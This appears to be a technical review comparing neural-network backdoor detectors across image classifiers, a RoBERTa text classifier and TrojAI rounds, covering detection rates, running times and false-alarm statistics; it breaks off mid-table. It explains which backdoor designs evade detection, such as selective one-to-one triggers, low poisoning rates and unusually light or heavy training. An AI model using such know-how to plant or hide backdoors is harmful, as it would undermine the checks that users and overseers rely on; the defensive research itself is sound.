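Two research groups tested Neural Cleanse and maximum-margin detection on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers and ranked them in opposite orders. Yang and colleagues found that maximum-margin detection succeeded in 72 percent of runs and Neural Cleanse in 55 percent, averaged over eight kinds of all-to-one backdoor. Yu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged 53 percent of the backdoored models and maximum-margin detection 33 percent. The groups used different attacks, poisoning rates and architectures, and changing any of these can change which detector performs best.

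### Searching away from a label's ordinary features

For each setting, Yang and colleagues ran every detector five times on each of ten clean and ten backdoored models, and scored the results by the joint rule. To make the backdoors as hard to detect as possible, they used the lowest poisoning rate for each attack at which the trigger still worked about 90 percent of the time.

They wanted to test class subspace orthogonalization, a change they make to the search in existing detectors. A search for an input that a network strongly classifies as a truck may find wheels and a cargo bed. If "truck" is the target label, the search can also find the trigger. The target's score therefore comes from both ordinary features and the trigger, while other labels' scores come from ordinary features alone. Keeping the search away from ordinary features should lower the other labels' scores much more than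 the target's.

For a simple linear classifier, excluding each label's ordinary feature from the search works exactly. Each label has a list of weights, and an input's score for that label is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the three features are "looks like a frog", "looks like a truck" and "contains the trigger". The weights for "frog" are (5, 0, 0) and those for "truck", the target, are (0, 3, 2). Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 5 for "frog" and √13, or about 3.6, for "truck", so "frog" looks more suspicious than the target. If the search for each label excludes that label's ordinary feature, the highest scores become 0 for "frog" and 2 for "truck", so the target looks more suspicious.

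Features in a deep network overlap, so the detector penalises ordinary features instead of forbidding them. Let S(x) be the list of internal features that the network computes for an image x at its last convolutional layer. For each label t, the detector uses a few clean images to learn a mask v, a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. It chooses the mask so that the network can recognise the label from the features the mask keeps and can't recognise it from the rest. The penalty on a candidate input z is

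C(z) = average of max(0, cos(S(z), v·S(x))) over the clean images x of label t.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A candidate that resembles an ordinary truck internally gets a penalty close to 1, and one that has nothing in common with a truck gets 0. Maximum-margin detection normally looks for the input with the largest margin between label t and the runner-up. With the penalty, it minimises

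−margin(z) + λ·C(z),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The per-label score is still the margin. Yang and colleagues add the same penalty to Neural Cleanse and to the pairwise search of Xiang and colleagues, applying it to clean images that carry the candidate trigger.

The table gives some of their results for all-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10. The warping trigger bends the whole image slightly, and the per-image trigger uses a different pattern for each image. In the "labels kept" attack, the altered training images keep their correct labels. The last trigger reduces the number of colours in the image.

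| Detector | Clean runs passed | Small patch | Faint chessboard | Warping | Per-image | Labels kept | Fewer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52% | 54% | 52% | 56% | 34% | 74% | 40% |
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 100% | 26% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| with penalty | 70% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 74% | 4% | 18% |
| Pairwise search | 62% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| with penalty | 72% | 54% | 100% | 62% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
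| Maximum margin | 86% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 30% | 0% |
| with penalty | 96% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 84% | 76% | 36% |

The penalty helped maximum-margin detection most where the original method did worst, and it reduced false positives from 14 to 4 percent of clean runs. With ten models per setting, a ten-point gain means only one more model detected, so the improvement on small patches is weak evidence. The gain from 30 to 76 percent on the "labels kept" attack is much harder to attribute to chance.

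Yang and colleagues also tried two attacks that make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. The penalty raised the success rate of maximum-margin detection from 4 to 60 percent of runs on one attack and from 0 to 40 percent on the other, but the detector still failed in many runs.

Tuning may explain part of the improvement. The researchers set λ to 400 for maximum-margin detection, which gave the best or joint best result on every measure when they tried five values on CIFAR-10. At 100, the detector passed 84 percent of clean runs and caught 70 percent of one-to-one patch backdoors, compared with 96 percent of each at 400. However, the same value also raised the share of clean runs passed and the detection rate for small patches on traffic signs and TinyImageNet.

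### Different attacks have different winners

Neural Cleanse with the penalty was the best detector for small patches, with a perfect score, but it succeeded in only 54 percent of runs on warping triggers, compared with 90 percent for plain maximum-margin detection. The pairwise search scored 100 percent on the faint chessboard and zero on the small patch.

These reversals occur because each search can represent only some kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse models a trigger as a pattern that covers part of the image, while the pairwise search models it as a small amount added to each pixel. Neither model fits a trigger that warps the image. The pairwise search is also poorly suited to patches that replace pixels, because the amount it would have to add depends on the underlying image. Maximum-margin detection makes no assumption about how the attacker applies the trigger.

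UNICORN, a trigger-inversion method that tries to learn how the trigger alters an image, had the highest success rate in the last column. But it also flagged 48 percent of clean runs, so an alarm from it is weak evidence of a backdoor. Its search does recover some information about the backdoor, since it named the right target far more often than chance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that one-to-one backdoors, which have only one source label, are consistently harder to detect than all-to-one backdoors at similar poisoning rates. For the warping trigger at a 5 percent poisoning rate, for example, maximum-margin detection fell from 90 percent with the all-to-one backdoor to zero with the one-to-one backdoor. The improved version with the penalty also fell, from 88 to 20 percent.

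For small patches at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, however, Neural Cleanse did slightly better on one-to-one backdoors than on all-to-one backdoors (94 percent against 90), and UNICORN did much better (80 against 54). The pairwise search and maximum-margin detection both caught every all-to-one chessboard backdoor, but on the one-to-one version the pairwise search again caught all of them while maximum-margin detection caught 32 percent.

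A theorem in the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues suggests why the number of source labels matters. It concerns the distance between the ordinary task and the task a backdoored model has learned, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of inputs and labels. Let p be the probability that an ordinary input is one on which the trigger would work, and q the probability that the triggered versions occur naturally. Let β describe how heavily triggered inputs feature in what the model has learned. If triggered inputs are more common in the backdoored task than in the ordinary one, then

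distance ≤ βp / (1 − q + βp).

Suppose that β is 0.05, q is practically zero and a classifier has ten equally common labels. An all-to-one backdoor has p = 0.9, which limits the distance to 4.3 percent, while a one-to-one backdoor has p = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 percent. A backdoor that works on fewer inputs leaves a smaller difference for a detector to find, although the theorem does not predict how any particular detector will perform.

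The share of inputs that matters here includes all those on which the trigger works, even ones the attacker did not mean to affect (collateral damage). Yang and colleagues trained a second, more selective version of each of four one-to-one backdoors. In each cell below, the first figure is for the usual version and the second is for the selective one.

| Trigger | Collateral damage | Maximum margin | With penalty |
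|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 54% → 25% | 66% → 40% | 96% → 70% |
| Faint chessboard | 58% → 24% | 32% → 0% | 78% → 66% |
| One pixel | 36% → 4% | 68% → 20% | 100% → 94% |
| Blended patch | 42% → 6% | 52% → 12% | 84% → 78% |

Both detectors did worse on all four selective versions. The one-to-one warping trigger, which maximum-margin detection always missed, had collateral damage of only 4 percent. Benchmarks that describe a backdoor only as one-to-one therefore omit important information, because a one-to-one backdoor with high collateral damage may be almost as easy to detect as an all-to-one backdoor.

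### The effect of the poisoning rate

According to Yang and colleagues, UNICORN's original paper reported 95 percent detection accuracy for patch triggers at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, but in their own test at 0.1 percent it reached only 54 percent. For BTI-DBF, which always reports a backdoor, label accuracy fell from 100 to 72 percent. Both comparisons are between a published result and a new experiment, so the models, patches and software may differ as well as the poisoning rate.

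A cleaner comparison comes from their own detector. They repeated four of the all-to-one CIFAR-10 attacks at a poisoning rate of 10 percent:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Maximum margin | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 5% → 10% | 90% → 98% | 88% → 96% |
| Per-image | 5% → 10% | 76% → 88% | 84% → 96% |
| Labels kept | 5% → 10% | 30% → 78% | 76% → 100% |
| Fewer colours | 1% → 10% | 0% → 66% | 36% → 88% |

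A higher poisoning rate made every backdoor easier to detect, some of them much easier. It did not change which of the two detectors did better on each trigger, but it narrowed the largest gaps between them. Tests on only heavily poisoned models may therefore make several detectors look about equally good when their results would differ widely on lightly poisoned ones.

The poisoning rate cannot explain why the two groups disagree about maximum-margin detection. Yu and colleagues altered 10 percent of the training images, which should have made their backdoors easier to find than those in Yang and colleagues' main experiments.

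### Changing the dataset or the network

Maximum-margin detection caught the all-to-one chessboard backdoor in every run on CIFAR-10, but in only 10 percent of runs on traffic signs and 28 percent on the 40-label subset of TinyImageNet. The poisoning rate was higher on both of those datasets than on CIFAR-10, so a lower rate can't explain the drop. But Yang and colleagues used a different network for each dataset in this test, so their results do not separate the effect of the images from that of the architecture.

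False-positive rates shifted just as much. Neural Cleanse flagged 28 percent of clean runs on CIFAR-10, 38 percent on traffic signs and 90 percent on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet it also found every small-patch backdoor and identified the right target, so the search worked and the problem was the rule for raising an alarm. The pairwise search showed the opposite pattern, flagging 38 percent of clean runs on CIFAR-10 and none on TinyImageNet.

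Yang and colleagues changed only the architecture in a smaller test on CIFAR-10. For selective patch backdoors, maximum-margin detection with the penalty succeeded in 70 percent of runs on ResNet-18 and 36 percent on VGG-16, both convolutional networks, and in 20 percent on a vision transformer. Without the penalty, the rates were 40 percent, zero and zero. The penalty improved detection on every network, but the success rate on ResNet-18 does not reliably predict the rate on the other two. Yang and colleagues give no false-positive rates for VGG-16 or the transformer.

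A larger test by Yu and colleagues shows architecture reversing a ranking. They planted patches of eight designs in five architectures and compared maximum-margin detection with DQ, a weight-analysis method that looks for a label with an unusually large average weight in the final layer. The table gives the number of backdoored models each method detected, out of 32 per architecture on CIFAR-10 and 40 on traffic signs. (The paper prints DQ's result for EfficientNet-B3 on traffic signs as 31 out of 0, presumably a slip for 40.)

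| Architecture | CIFAR-10: maximum margin | CIFAR-10: DQ | Signs: maximum margin | Signs: DQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 28 | 19 | 17 | 31 |
| Small convolutional network | 14 | 1 | 34 | 34 |
| GoogLeNet | 2 | 32 | 7 | 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 31 | 31 | 40 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

DQ caught 71 of 72 backdoored ResNet-18 models and none of the 72 built on PreActResNet-18. The two architectures have the same depth and differ mainly in the order of operations within each block. The best choice of detector nonetheless changes from DQ on ResNet-18 to maximum-margin detection on PreActResNet-18.

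The reason is probably that networks store backdoors in different ways. The final layer gives each label a score by multiplying the image's internal features by the label's weights and adding a constant, the bias. Training can make the target label score highest on triggered images by increasing its weights, raising its bias, or rearranging its weights without changing their average. Yu and colleagues found all three changes, depending on the trigger and the network. DQ measures only the average weight, so it misses a backdoor that depends on one of the other two changes.

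### Re-testing seven older detectors

Yu and colleagues ran seven published detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. Besides the methods already described, the seven include FeatureRE, which reconstructs triggers among a network's internal features, and FreeEagle and DF-TND, which start from random noise. The four dataset columns give true-positive rates.

| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Signs | TinyImageNet | All backdoored models flagged | All clean models flagged |
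|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE | 95% | 86% | 87% | 92% | 87.85% | 59.05% |
| DQ | 15% | 57% | 76% | 43% | 64.08% | 11.43% |
| Neural Cleanse | 100% | 53% | 54% | 70% | 45.33% | 13.81% |
| FeatureRE | 75% | 27% | 37% | 69% | 43.67% | 12.86% |
| Maximum margin | 60% | 33% | 41% | 34% | 38.67% | 21.43% |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 27% | 46% | 24% | 37.92% | 12.38% |
| DF-TND | 40% | 20% | 21% | 27% | 22.42% | 10.48% |

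The printed total of 45.33 percent for Neural Cleanse seems to be a mistake, because weighting its rate on each dataset by the number of models gives 58.3 percent. Neural Cleanse ranks third with either figure.

BARBIE has the highest true-positive rate on three of the four datasets, but it also flags most clean models. A flag multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by the detector's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. This ratio is 1.5 for BARBIE, the lowest of the seven detectors, and 5.6 for DQ. But DQ has the lowest true-positive rate on digits, where it also flags nearly half of the clean models.

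Most of these results are far worse than the original papers would suggest, and the reasons differ by detector. Neural Cleanse reproduced its original success on the digit models, where conditions were similar and all the backdoors used patches. It caught all 20 backdoored models and flagged none of the 22 clean ones. Its rate fell on the other datasets, where patches were only one of seven to ten kinds of trigger. Yang and colleagues also mixed patches with other triggers, and its average of 55 percent in their CIFAR-10 experiments is close to the 53 percent here. Since the two groups got similar results for Neural Cleanse, the reversal between them comes almost entirely from their results for maximum-margin detection.

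Yu and colleagues point out that maximum-margin detection was originally tested on only a few architectures. Its results do vary greatly by architecture, but unfamiliar networks cannot fully explain its poor results, because it caught 8 of 32 patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which it is supposed to handle. Yang and colleagues reported that it succeeded in 82 percent of runs with the same architecture and dataset, but with a far lower poisoning rate and a stricter scoring rule.

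Badly chosen thresholds are an unlikely cause. Yu and colleagues found that the published thresholds for Neural Cleanse, DQ and maximum-margin detection did not work well on new combinations of dataset and architecture, so they chose new ones for each combination, which should have helped. Maximum-margin detection still flagged 21 percent of clean models, compared with the 5 percent that its original p-value threshold is meant to allow, and a stricter threshold would have lowered its true-positive rate further.

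Thresholds may matter more for BARBIE, which relies on the range of measurements found in clean models. Yu and colleagues suggest that this range was unreliable because their clean models, trained from scratch with different seeds, varied. The small number of models may also have contributed. They had 160 clean models to set up the detectors, or about nine for each combination of dataset and architecture if they divided them evenly. When nine models define a range, a tenth model from the same population falls outside it 20 percent of the time. A clean model is more likely to fall outside at least one range when a detector checks several measurements.

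Some of the tests also departed from the published methods. To save time on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND on only the suspected target label of each model. They ran the complete search only on the digit and CIFAR-10 models. They say the shortcut had a negligible effect on accuracy, but Neural Cleanse normally decides by comparing labels, and a defender does not know which label to suspect. Traffic signs and TinyImageNet supply 1,000 of the 1,200 backdoored models, so most of the Neural Cleanse result comes from a modified procedure that had extra information.

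The testers' interests may also have affected the results. In each study, the group's own new detector did best overall. David Miller and George Kesidis, who worked with Yang, are also among the inventors of maximum-margin detection, so they had the experience and motivation to get good results from it. Yu's group had less of both. Neither group necessarily ran the method incorrectly, and the simplest check would be for each to run its version on the other's models.

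Differences in training are another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a method that adapts the size of each weight's updates, while Yu and colleagues used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Maximum-margin detection relies on the network becoming overconfident about the trigger, which may depend on the training method. Neither group tested this, but other experiments have shown that training choices can make a backdoor easier or harder to find.

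### How intensely the model learned the backdoor

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how strongly a model learns from the altered examples while keeping the task and the trigger the same. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They compared ordinary training with very light training, which stops once the backdoor works, and very heavy training, which continues long afterwards.

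One study tested PICCOLO and DBS, which reconstruct triggers for text, and a classifier trained on the weight statistics of example models. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, PICCOLO had caught 81 percent of the backdoored models, and the other two methods had each caught 69 percent. In the new experiments, PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models, even with ordinary training. The weight classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100 percent to zero when the training intensity changed.

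Light and heavy training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after ordinary training and 5.0 after light training. A search could find the true trigger and still reject it because it did not force the target label strongly enough. After heavy training, the model responded to little besides the exact trigger, so nearby candidates did not help guide the search towards it. Heavy training also moved the weights far from those of the example models, which explains the weight classifier's failure.

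Heavy training hid backdoors better from DBS and the weight classifier, while light training hid them better from PICCOLO. Each kind of training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. If harder and easier were equally likely, 12 or more out of 18 would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general rule. The size of some of the drops in detection is more convincing. Yan and colleagues studied only one model and two datasets, and in these experiments they measured detection on backdoored models without a matching false-positive rate.

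Attackers could choose their training settings to evade a particular detector, but few comparisons test every detector the same way against an attacker who knows how that detector works.

### Moving detectors between TrojAI rounds

TrojAI's evaluators did not invent the detectors they tested, which makes the programme a useful check on comparisons by competing groups. Reese and colleagues list ROC-AUC scores for trigger inversion by three teams. The rounds outside language were:

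| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | | |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | | |
| Images, September 2022 | | 0.86 | |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | | |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | | 1.00 | |
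| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | | 1.00 | |
| Android apps, November 2023 | | 0.99 | |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | | 0.71 | |

Purdue and SRI stayed close together in the early image rounds, and Indiana stayed well behind. This looks more stable than the results for published detectors, but the teams could revise their methods for every round and train them on examples from that round. The scores therefore show that a good team could keep up with new models, but not that a detector built for one round would work in the next.

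Reese and colleagues ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on models from all three rounds. Most did much worse on models from other rounds than on those from their own. Among the December detectors, ARM-UCSD's did slightly better than SRI's on December models but slightly worse on models from the other two rounds. Some of the Purdue team's later detectors generalised more widely, with good results on August and February models and reasonable results on December models.

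The evaluators measured these results by cross-entropy, so some of the losses may come from poor calibration rather than an inability to rank the models. ROC-AUC for the same tests would separate the two problems.

In the February 2021 round, several detectors overfitted to the published training models. They did about equally well on the test and holdout sets, though, so repeated submissions do not seem to have inflated their test scores. The hidden scores therefore seem to be fair estimates of detector performance on new models made by the same process, but they poorly predict performance on models from another round.

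In a broader analysis, Reese and colleagues found that TrojAI detectors were often insensitive to the choice of well-known architectures and datasets, but that teams did poorly on newer architectures. The teams could usually train on examples of the architectures in the test, whereas DQ relies on a single fixed assumption about what a backdoor looks like, which may explain why DQ failed completely on PreActResNet-18. Reese and colleagues also found that the inspected models' number of training passes, batch size and learning rate significantly affected accuracy, which fits the findings about training intensity.

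A detector's own settings can matter as much as the models. Reese and colleagues studied two leading object-detection entries, with ROC-AUC scores of 0.987 and 0.992, that both train a classifier made of many small decision trees. They varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the range the entry's team had recommended. They retrained the detector with each value and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

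| Setting varied in the first detector | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Minimum examples in a final branch | 1% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5% |
| Number of trees | 6% |
| Learning rate | 10% |
| Number of features each tree may use | 21% |

Good and bad learning rates overlapped so much that the evaluators could not identify a safe range. The second detector's error rate varied less, from 7 to 9 percent across the five settings tested. For each of two settings that affect the measurements it takes from each model, the 128 values tested produced exactly 1,024 wrong verdicts in total, which is what would happen if it misclassified the same eight models at every value. The 0.005 gap between the two detectors' ROC-AUC scores is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of them for a new collection of models, because the user would have to retrain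 the detector and might not find the best settings.

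## Why do running time and false alarms grow with the number of labels?

Neural Cleanse and similar detectors treat every label in turn as a possible target. Each extra label adds another search, so the detector takes longer. It also adds another score that could look suspicious by chance, so a detector with a fixed threshold tends to flag more clean models.

### The cost of a search

Trigger inversion improves a candidate trigger in small steps. At each step, the detector adds the candidate to some images and runs them through the network, which is the forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how a small change to each part of the trigger would affect the result, and the detector adjusts the trigger accordingly. The total amount of computation is

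cost = candidates × restarts × steps × images per step × cost of one forward and backward pass.

A candidate is a label, or pair of labels, for which the detector runs a search. Restarts repeat the search for the same candidate from different random starting points, in case one search gets stuck on a poor solution. Maximum-margin detection uses 30 restarts per label, but each processes only one image per step because the method needs no clean images.

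With K labels, a label-by-label search has K candidates and a search over ordered pairs of source and target labels has K(K − 1). Suppose that each search takes 1,000 steps with 32 images per step, and that a forward and backward pass takes a millisecond per image. One search then takes 32 seconds, which gives these totals:

| Labels | Label searches | Time | Pair searches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
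| 10 | 10 | 5 minutes | 90 | 48 minutes |
| 43 | 43 | 23 minutes | 1,806 | 16 hours |
| 200 | 200 | 1.8 hours | 39,800 | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 hours | 999,000 | 1 year |

Doubling the number of labels doubles the running time of a label-by-label search and roughly quadruples that of a pairwise search. As Wang and colleagues point out, adding processors only divides the time by a constant.

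A search for one pair can be much quicker than a search for one label. *MM-BD* reports times for both kinds of search on ten-label CIFAR-10 classifiers. The pairwise search of Xiang and colleagues took 342.5 seconds, or 3.8 seconds per pair, and Neural Cleanse took 308.4 seconds, or 31 seconds per label. One likely reason is that the pairwise search stops once its perturbation works on enough images, while Neural Cleanse keeps shrinking its trigger. As labels are added, the faster growth in the number of pairs outweighs this advantage. If the time per search stayed the same, a 200-label model would take Neural Cleanse 1.7 hours and the pairwise search 42 hours.

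### Measured running times

Yu and colleagues measured the average time per model for several detectors on a computer with two RTX 3090 graphics processors. They left out the time needed to load the data and the model. Dividing their totals by the number of labels gives the time per label:

| Dataset | Labels | Neural Cleanse | Per label | BARBIE | Per label | Maximum margin | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
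| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 230.7 s | 23 s | 91.0 s | 9 s | 2.0 s | 0.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 383.2 s | 38 s | 176.7 s | 18 s | 16.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 4,382.8 s | 102 s | 3,626.1 s | 84 s | 66.4 s | 1.5 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | over 24 hours | over 432 s | 19,235 s | 96 s | 1,810.1 s | 9.1 s |

Neural Cleanse takes at least 19 times as long per label on TinyImageNet as on digits, so terms in the formula other than the number of labels must also have grown.

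The digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers both have ten labels, but the digit images are slightly smaller and have no colour. Yu and colleagues used two small networks to classify the digits, whereas their six CIFAR-10 architectures include much larger networks, in which each pass takes longer.

The increase from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs is harder to explain. Both datasets have colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Yu and colleagues used the same six architectures for both. Maximum-margin detection took about the same time per label on each, which suggests that the time per pass hardly changed. But Neural Cleanse took 2.7 times as long per label on signs, even though that dataset has fewer training images. The searches may have needed more steps. The total may also be an estimate, because Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on only one label per model for signs and TinyImageNet, and probably multiplied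 the time by the number of labels.

TinyImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many pixels as the sign images. A convolutional layer repeats the same calculation at every position in an image, so its computation also grows about fourfold. This alone would raise the time per label from 102 to about 408 seconds. However, TinyImageNet also has more training images, and three of the four architectures used with it are different.

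BARBIE takes a measurement for every ordered pair of labels, so its times follow a different pattern. It took 1.96 seconds per pair on CIFAR-10 and 2.01 on traffic signs, so its total time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of pairs, K(K − 1). On TinyImageNet the time per pair fell to 0.48 seconds. This may be because the network changed, or because part of BARBIE's work grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

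The running time of Neural Cleanse also depends heavily on the network and the images, as Wang and colleagues' timings show. On a face classifier with 1,283 labels, the method took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. For the most complicated models in their tests, which had 2,622 labels, they estimated that a full analysis would take up to 17 days. The number of labels had only doubled, but the total time was up to 78 times as long because each label took up to about 560 seconds. These models were deeper, and their images had 19 times as many pixels.

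The same detector can have very different running times on the same dataset. In *MM-BD*, Neural Cleanse took 412.5 seconds on traffic signs, less than a tenth of the time Yu and colleagues report on the same model of graphics processor. The *MM-BD* experiment used one clean image per label and MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, while Yu and colleagues averaged over six architectures and describe Neural Cleanse as using the training set. A published running time is therefore hard to interpret without the architecture, the number of images and the stopping rule.

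Yu and colleagues write in their introduction that Neural Cleanse needs over 8 days for a model with 250 labels. This figure is doubtful because the experiments in the paper they cite, by Wang and colleagues, do not support it. The models listed in that paper have 10, 43, 65, 1,283 or 2,622 labels. Eight days for 250 labels would be about 46 minutes per label, compared with about 9 minutes for the slowest models that Wang and colleagues describe. At that rate, 250 labels would take about 39 hours. A larger network could take 8 days, and Yu and colleagues' own result of over 24 hours for 200 labels does not rule this out, because it is only a lower bound.

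### How slow detectors distort the tests

A detector must be run on every model in a test, so the total running time grows with the number of models. Yu and colleagues' smaller test included 798 traffic-sign models and 324 TinyImageNet models. At the speeds in their table, running Neural Cleanse on every label would have taken 40 days for the traffic-sign models and at least 324 days for the TinyImageNet models.

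This is why they searched only the "putative target class" of each model in these two datasets when they ran Neural Cleanse and two other slow detectors. They attribute the practice to *MM-BD*, but *MM-BD* shortened only the pairwise search. On CIFAR-100, traffic signs and TinyImageNet, it replaced a search for every pair with a search for every possible target, which reduced the number of searches on signs from 1,806 to 43. It still searched every label, and it did not shorten Neural Cleanse.

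The same shortcut would not have sped up the three detectors in Yu and colleagues' test, which already work label by label. In a note to their table, they also describe the times as covering all classes but state that they estimated only the putative target class. This most naturally means that they searched one label per model, the known target if the model had a backdoor.

Because the test searched only the target label, it cannot measure whether the detector would have identified that label in a full search. The detector might have found a smaller trigger for an innocent label and flagged that one instead. Neural Cleanse also cannot compute an anomaly index from a single norm, so the test must have relied on some other comparison.

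False alarms are an even bigger problem. Each of the 43 labels in a clean traffic-sign model could cause a false alarm, but searching a single label can reveal at most one. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the label to search in clean models, which have no target.

More labels could raise or lower the true-positive rate. In a full search, the detector might flag a backdoored model because of an innocent label while missing the real target, which would raise a score based only on the verdict. The score could fall if norms vary so widely among the innocent labels that they hide the target.

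Yu and colleagues claim that the shortcut hardly affected accuracy but report no comparison to support this. They could have made one with little extra computation by scoring the digit and CIFAR-10 models, on which they ran the full search, with and without the other nine labels. A more demanding check would be to run the full search on 20 clean and 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, which would take about two days at their measured speed.

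A detector can also be too slow to include in a comparison. Yang and colleagues left UNICORN out of their TinyImageNet experiments because of its "prohibitive runtime", even though they used only 40 of the dataset's 200 labels. Their design required five runs of each detector on each of 160 models (ten clean models and ten for each of 15 kinds of backdoor), or 800 runs in total. At an hour per run, a detector would have needed 33 days. They therefore compared UNICORN with the other detectors only on the datasets with 10 and 43 labels.

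The experiments in *MM-BD* also became smaller as the number of labels grew. *MM-BD* trained 30 clean models for each of the other datasets but only 10 for TinyImageNet, and it tested only one kind of backdoor there because training took so long. It ran one rival detector, a classifier trained on example models, only on CIFAR-10 because that run took 32 hours. Maximum-margin detection flagged none of the ten clean TinyImageNet models, but so few models cannot rule out a false-positive rate as high as 31 percent.

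### Why more labels mean more false alarms

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its norm is more than two standard deviations below the median, as estimated from the median absolute deviation. If the norms of clean labels follow a normal distribution, each label has a 2.3 percent chance of falling this low. If the labels are also independent, the chance that at least one of K labels does so is

1 − (1 − 0.023)ᴷ.

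The table shows how this affects clean models. The last column gives the median anomaly index of the label with the smallest norm.

| Labels | Average number of labels flagged | Clean models flagged | Typical index of the most extreme label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 43 | 1.0 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 99% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 23 | almost 100% | 3.2 |

More labels also make it harder to identify the target in a backdoored model. A target with an anomaly index of 2.5 would usually have the highest index in a ten-label model, but in a 1,000-label model another label would usually have a higher one. The number of candidates grows faster when a detector searches pairs of labels. If each pair had the same 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm, the 90 pairs in a ten-label model would produce at least one false alarm 87 percent of the time.

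Wang and colleagues take an index above 3 to mean a probability of more than 99.7 percent that the model has a backdoor, without allowing for the number of labels. A normally distributed value lies within three standard deviations of the centre 99.7 percent of the time, but this applies to a single label chosen in advance. Under the assumptions above, a clean model with 1,283 labels would have at least one label more than three standard deviations below the median 82 percent of the time. Their backdoored face classifier had an index of 3.91, which a clean model with the same number of labels would reach about 6 percent of the time. This is still evidence of a backdoor, but much weaker evidence than a 99.7 percent probability would be.

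By the same calculation, testing only the target label could greatly understate the false alarm rate of a full search. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse flagged 12.8 percent of clean traffic-sign models. If they searched one label per model, and each of the 43 labels had the same independent chance of a false alarm, a full search would flag 99.7 percent of clean models. The real figure could be far lower, because a full search would use a different comparison and false alarms on different labels may not be independent.

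### Correcting for the number of labels

The simplest correction is to raise the threshold until only 5 percent of clean models have any label beyond it. For independent labels, each label may then have a false-alarm chance of at most

1 − 0.95^(1/K).

This is about 0.5 percent for ten labels and 0.03 percent for 200. A stricter threshold also misses more backdoors. Suppose that the target labels of backdoored models have an average index of 3, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 would catch 84 percent of them. The corrected thresholds catch fewer:

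| Labels | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Targets caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 67% |
| 43 | 3.0 | 48% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 19% |

The correction mainly reduces detection of weak backdoors. If the targets had an average index of 6, the threshold for 200 labels would still catch 99 percent of them. A benchmark with only strong backdoors can therefore make the correction seem to have almost no effect on detection.

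Some detectors build the correction into a p-value. Maximum-margin detection sets aside the largest of its K margins, fits a distribution to the others, and calculates

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1),

where r is the largest margin and H(r) is the probability that an innocent label has a margin of at most r. The exponent works as in the pairwise search, so if the fitted distribution is correct, a threshold of 0.05 gives the same 5 percent false-positive rate for any number of labels.

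The correction depends on the far end of the fitted distribution, where there are few or no observations. With ten labels, the detector flags a margin that an innocent label would exceed about once in 176 times, but it estimates this cut-off from only nine values. With 200 labels, the cut-off is about once in 3,880 times, estimated from 199 values. In both cases, the detector would need about 20 times as many values to expect one beyond the cut-off, so it has to extrapolate. More labels make the fit more stable, but an incorrect assumption about the distribution's shape can still cause many more false alarms than intended.

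A defender who has clean example models does not have to assume that scores are normally distributed or that labels are independent. They run the complete detector on each example and record only the most extreme index. The defender then flags an inspected model if its most extreme index is higher than nearly all of the recorded ones. This method accounts for the number of labels, provided that the examples have the same labels as the inspected model and resemble it.

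The defender needs at least 19 clean models to set a threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, because a new clean model then has a one in 20 chance of having a higher index than all of them. Neural Cleanse takes over 24 hours per TinyImageNet model, so setting the threshold would take more than 19 days. Having many labels therefore makes a reliable threshold more important but slower to obtain.

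### Label count is not the only cause

Measured false-positive rates do not closely match the calculated rates. The table compares the calculated rates with the share of clean models or runs that Neural Cleanse flagged in two sets of experiments.

| Dataset | Labels | Predicted | Yang and colleagues | *MM-BD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
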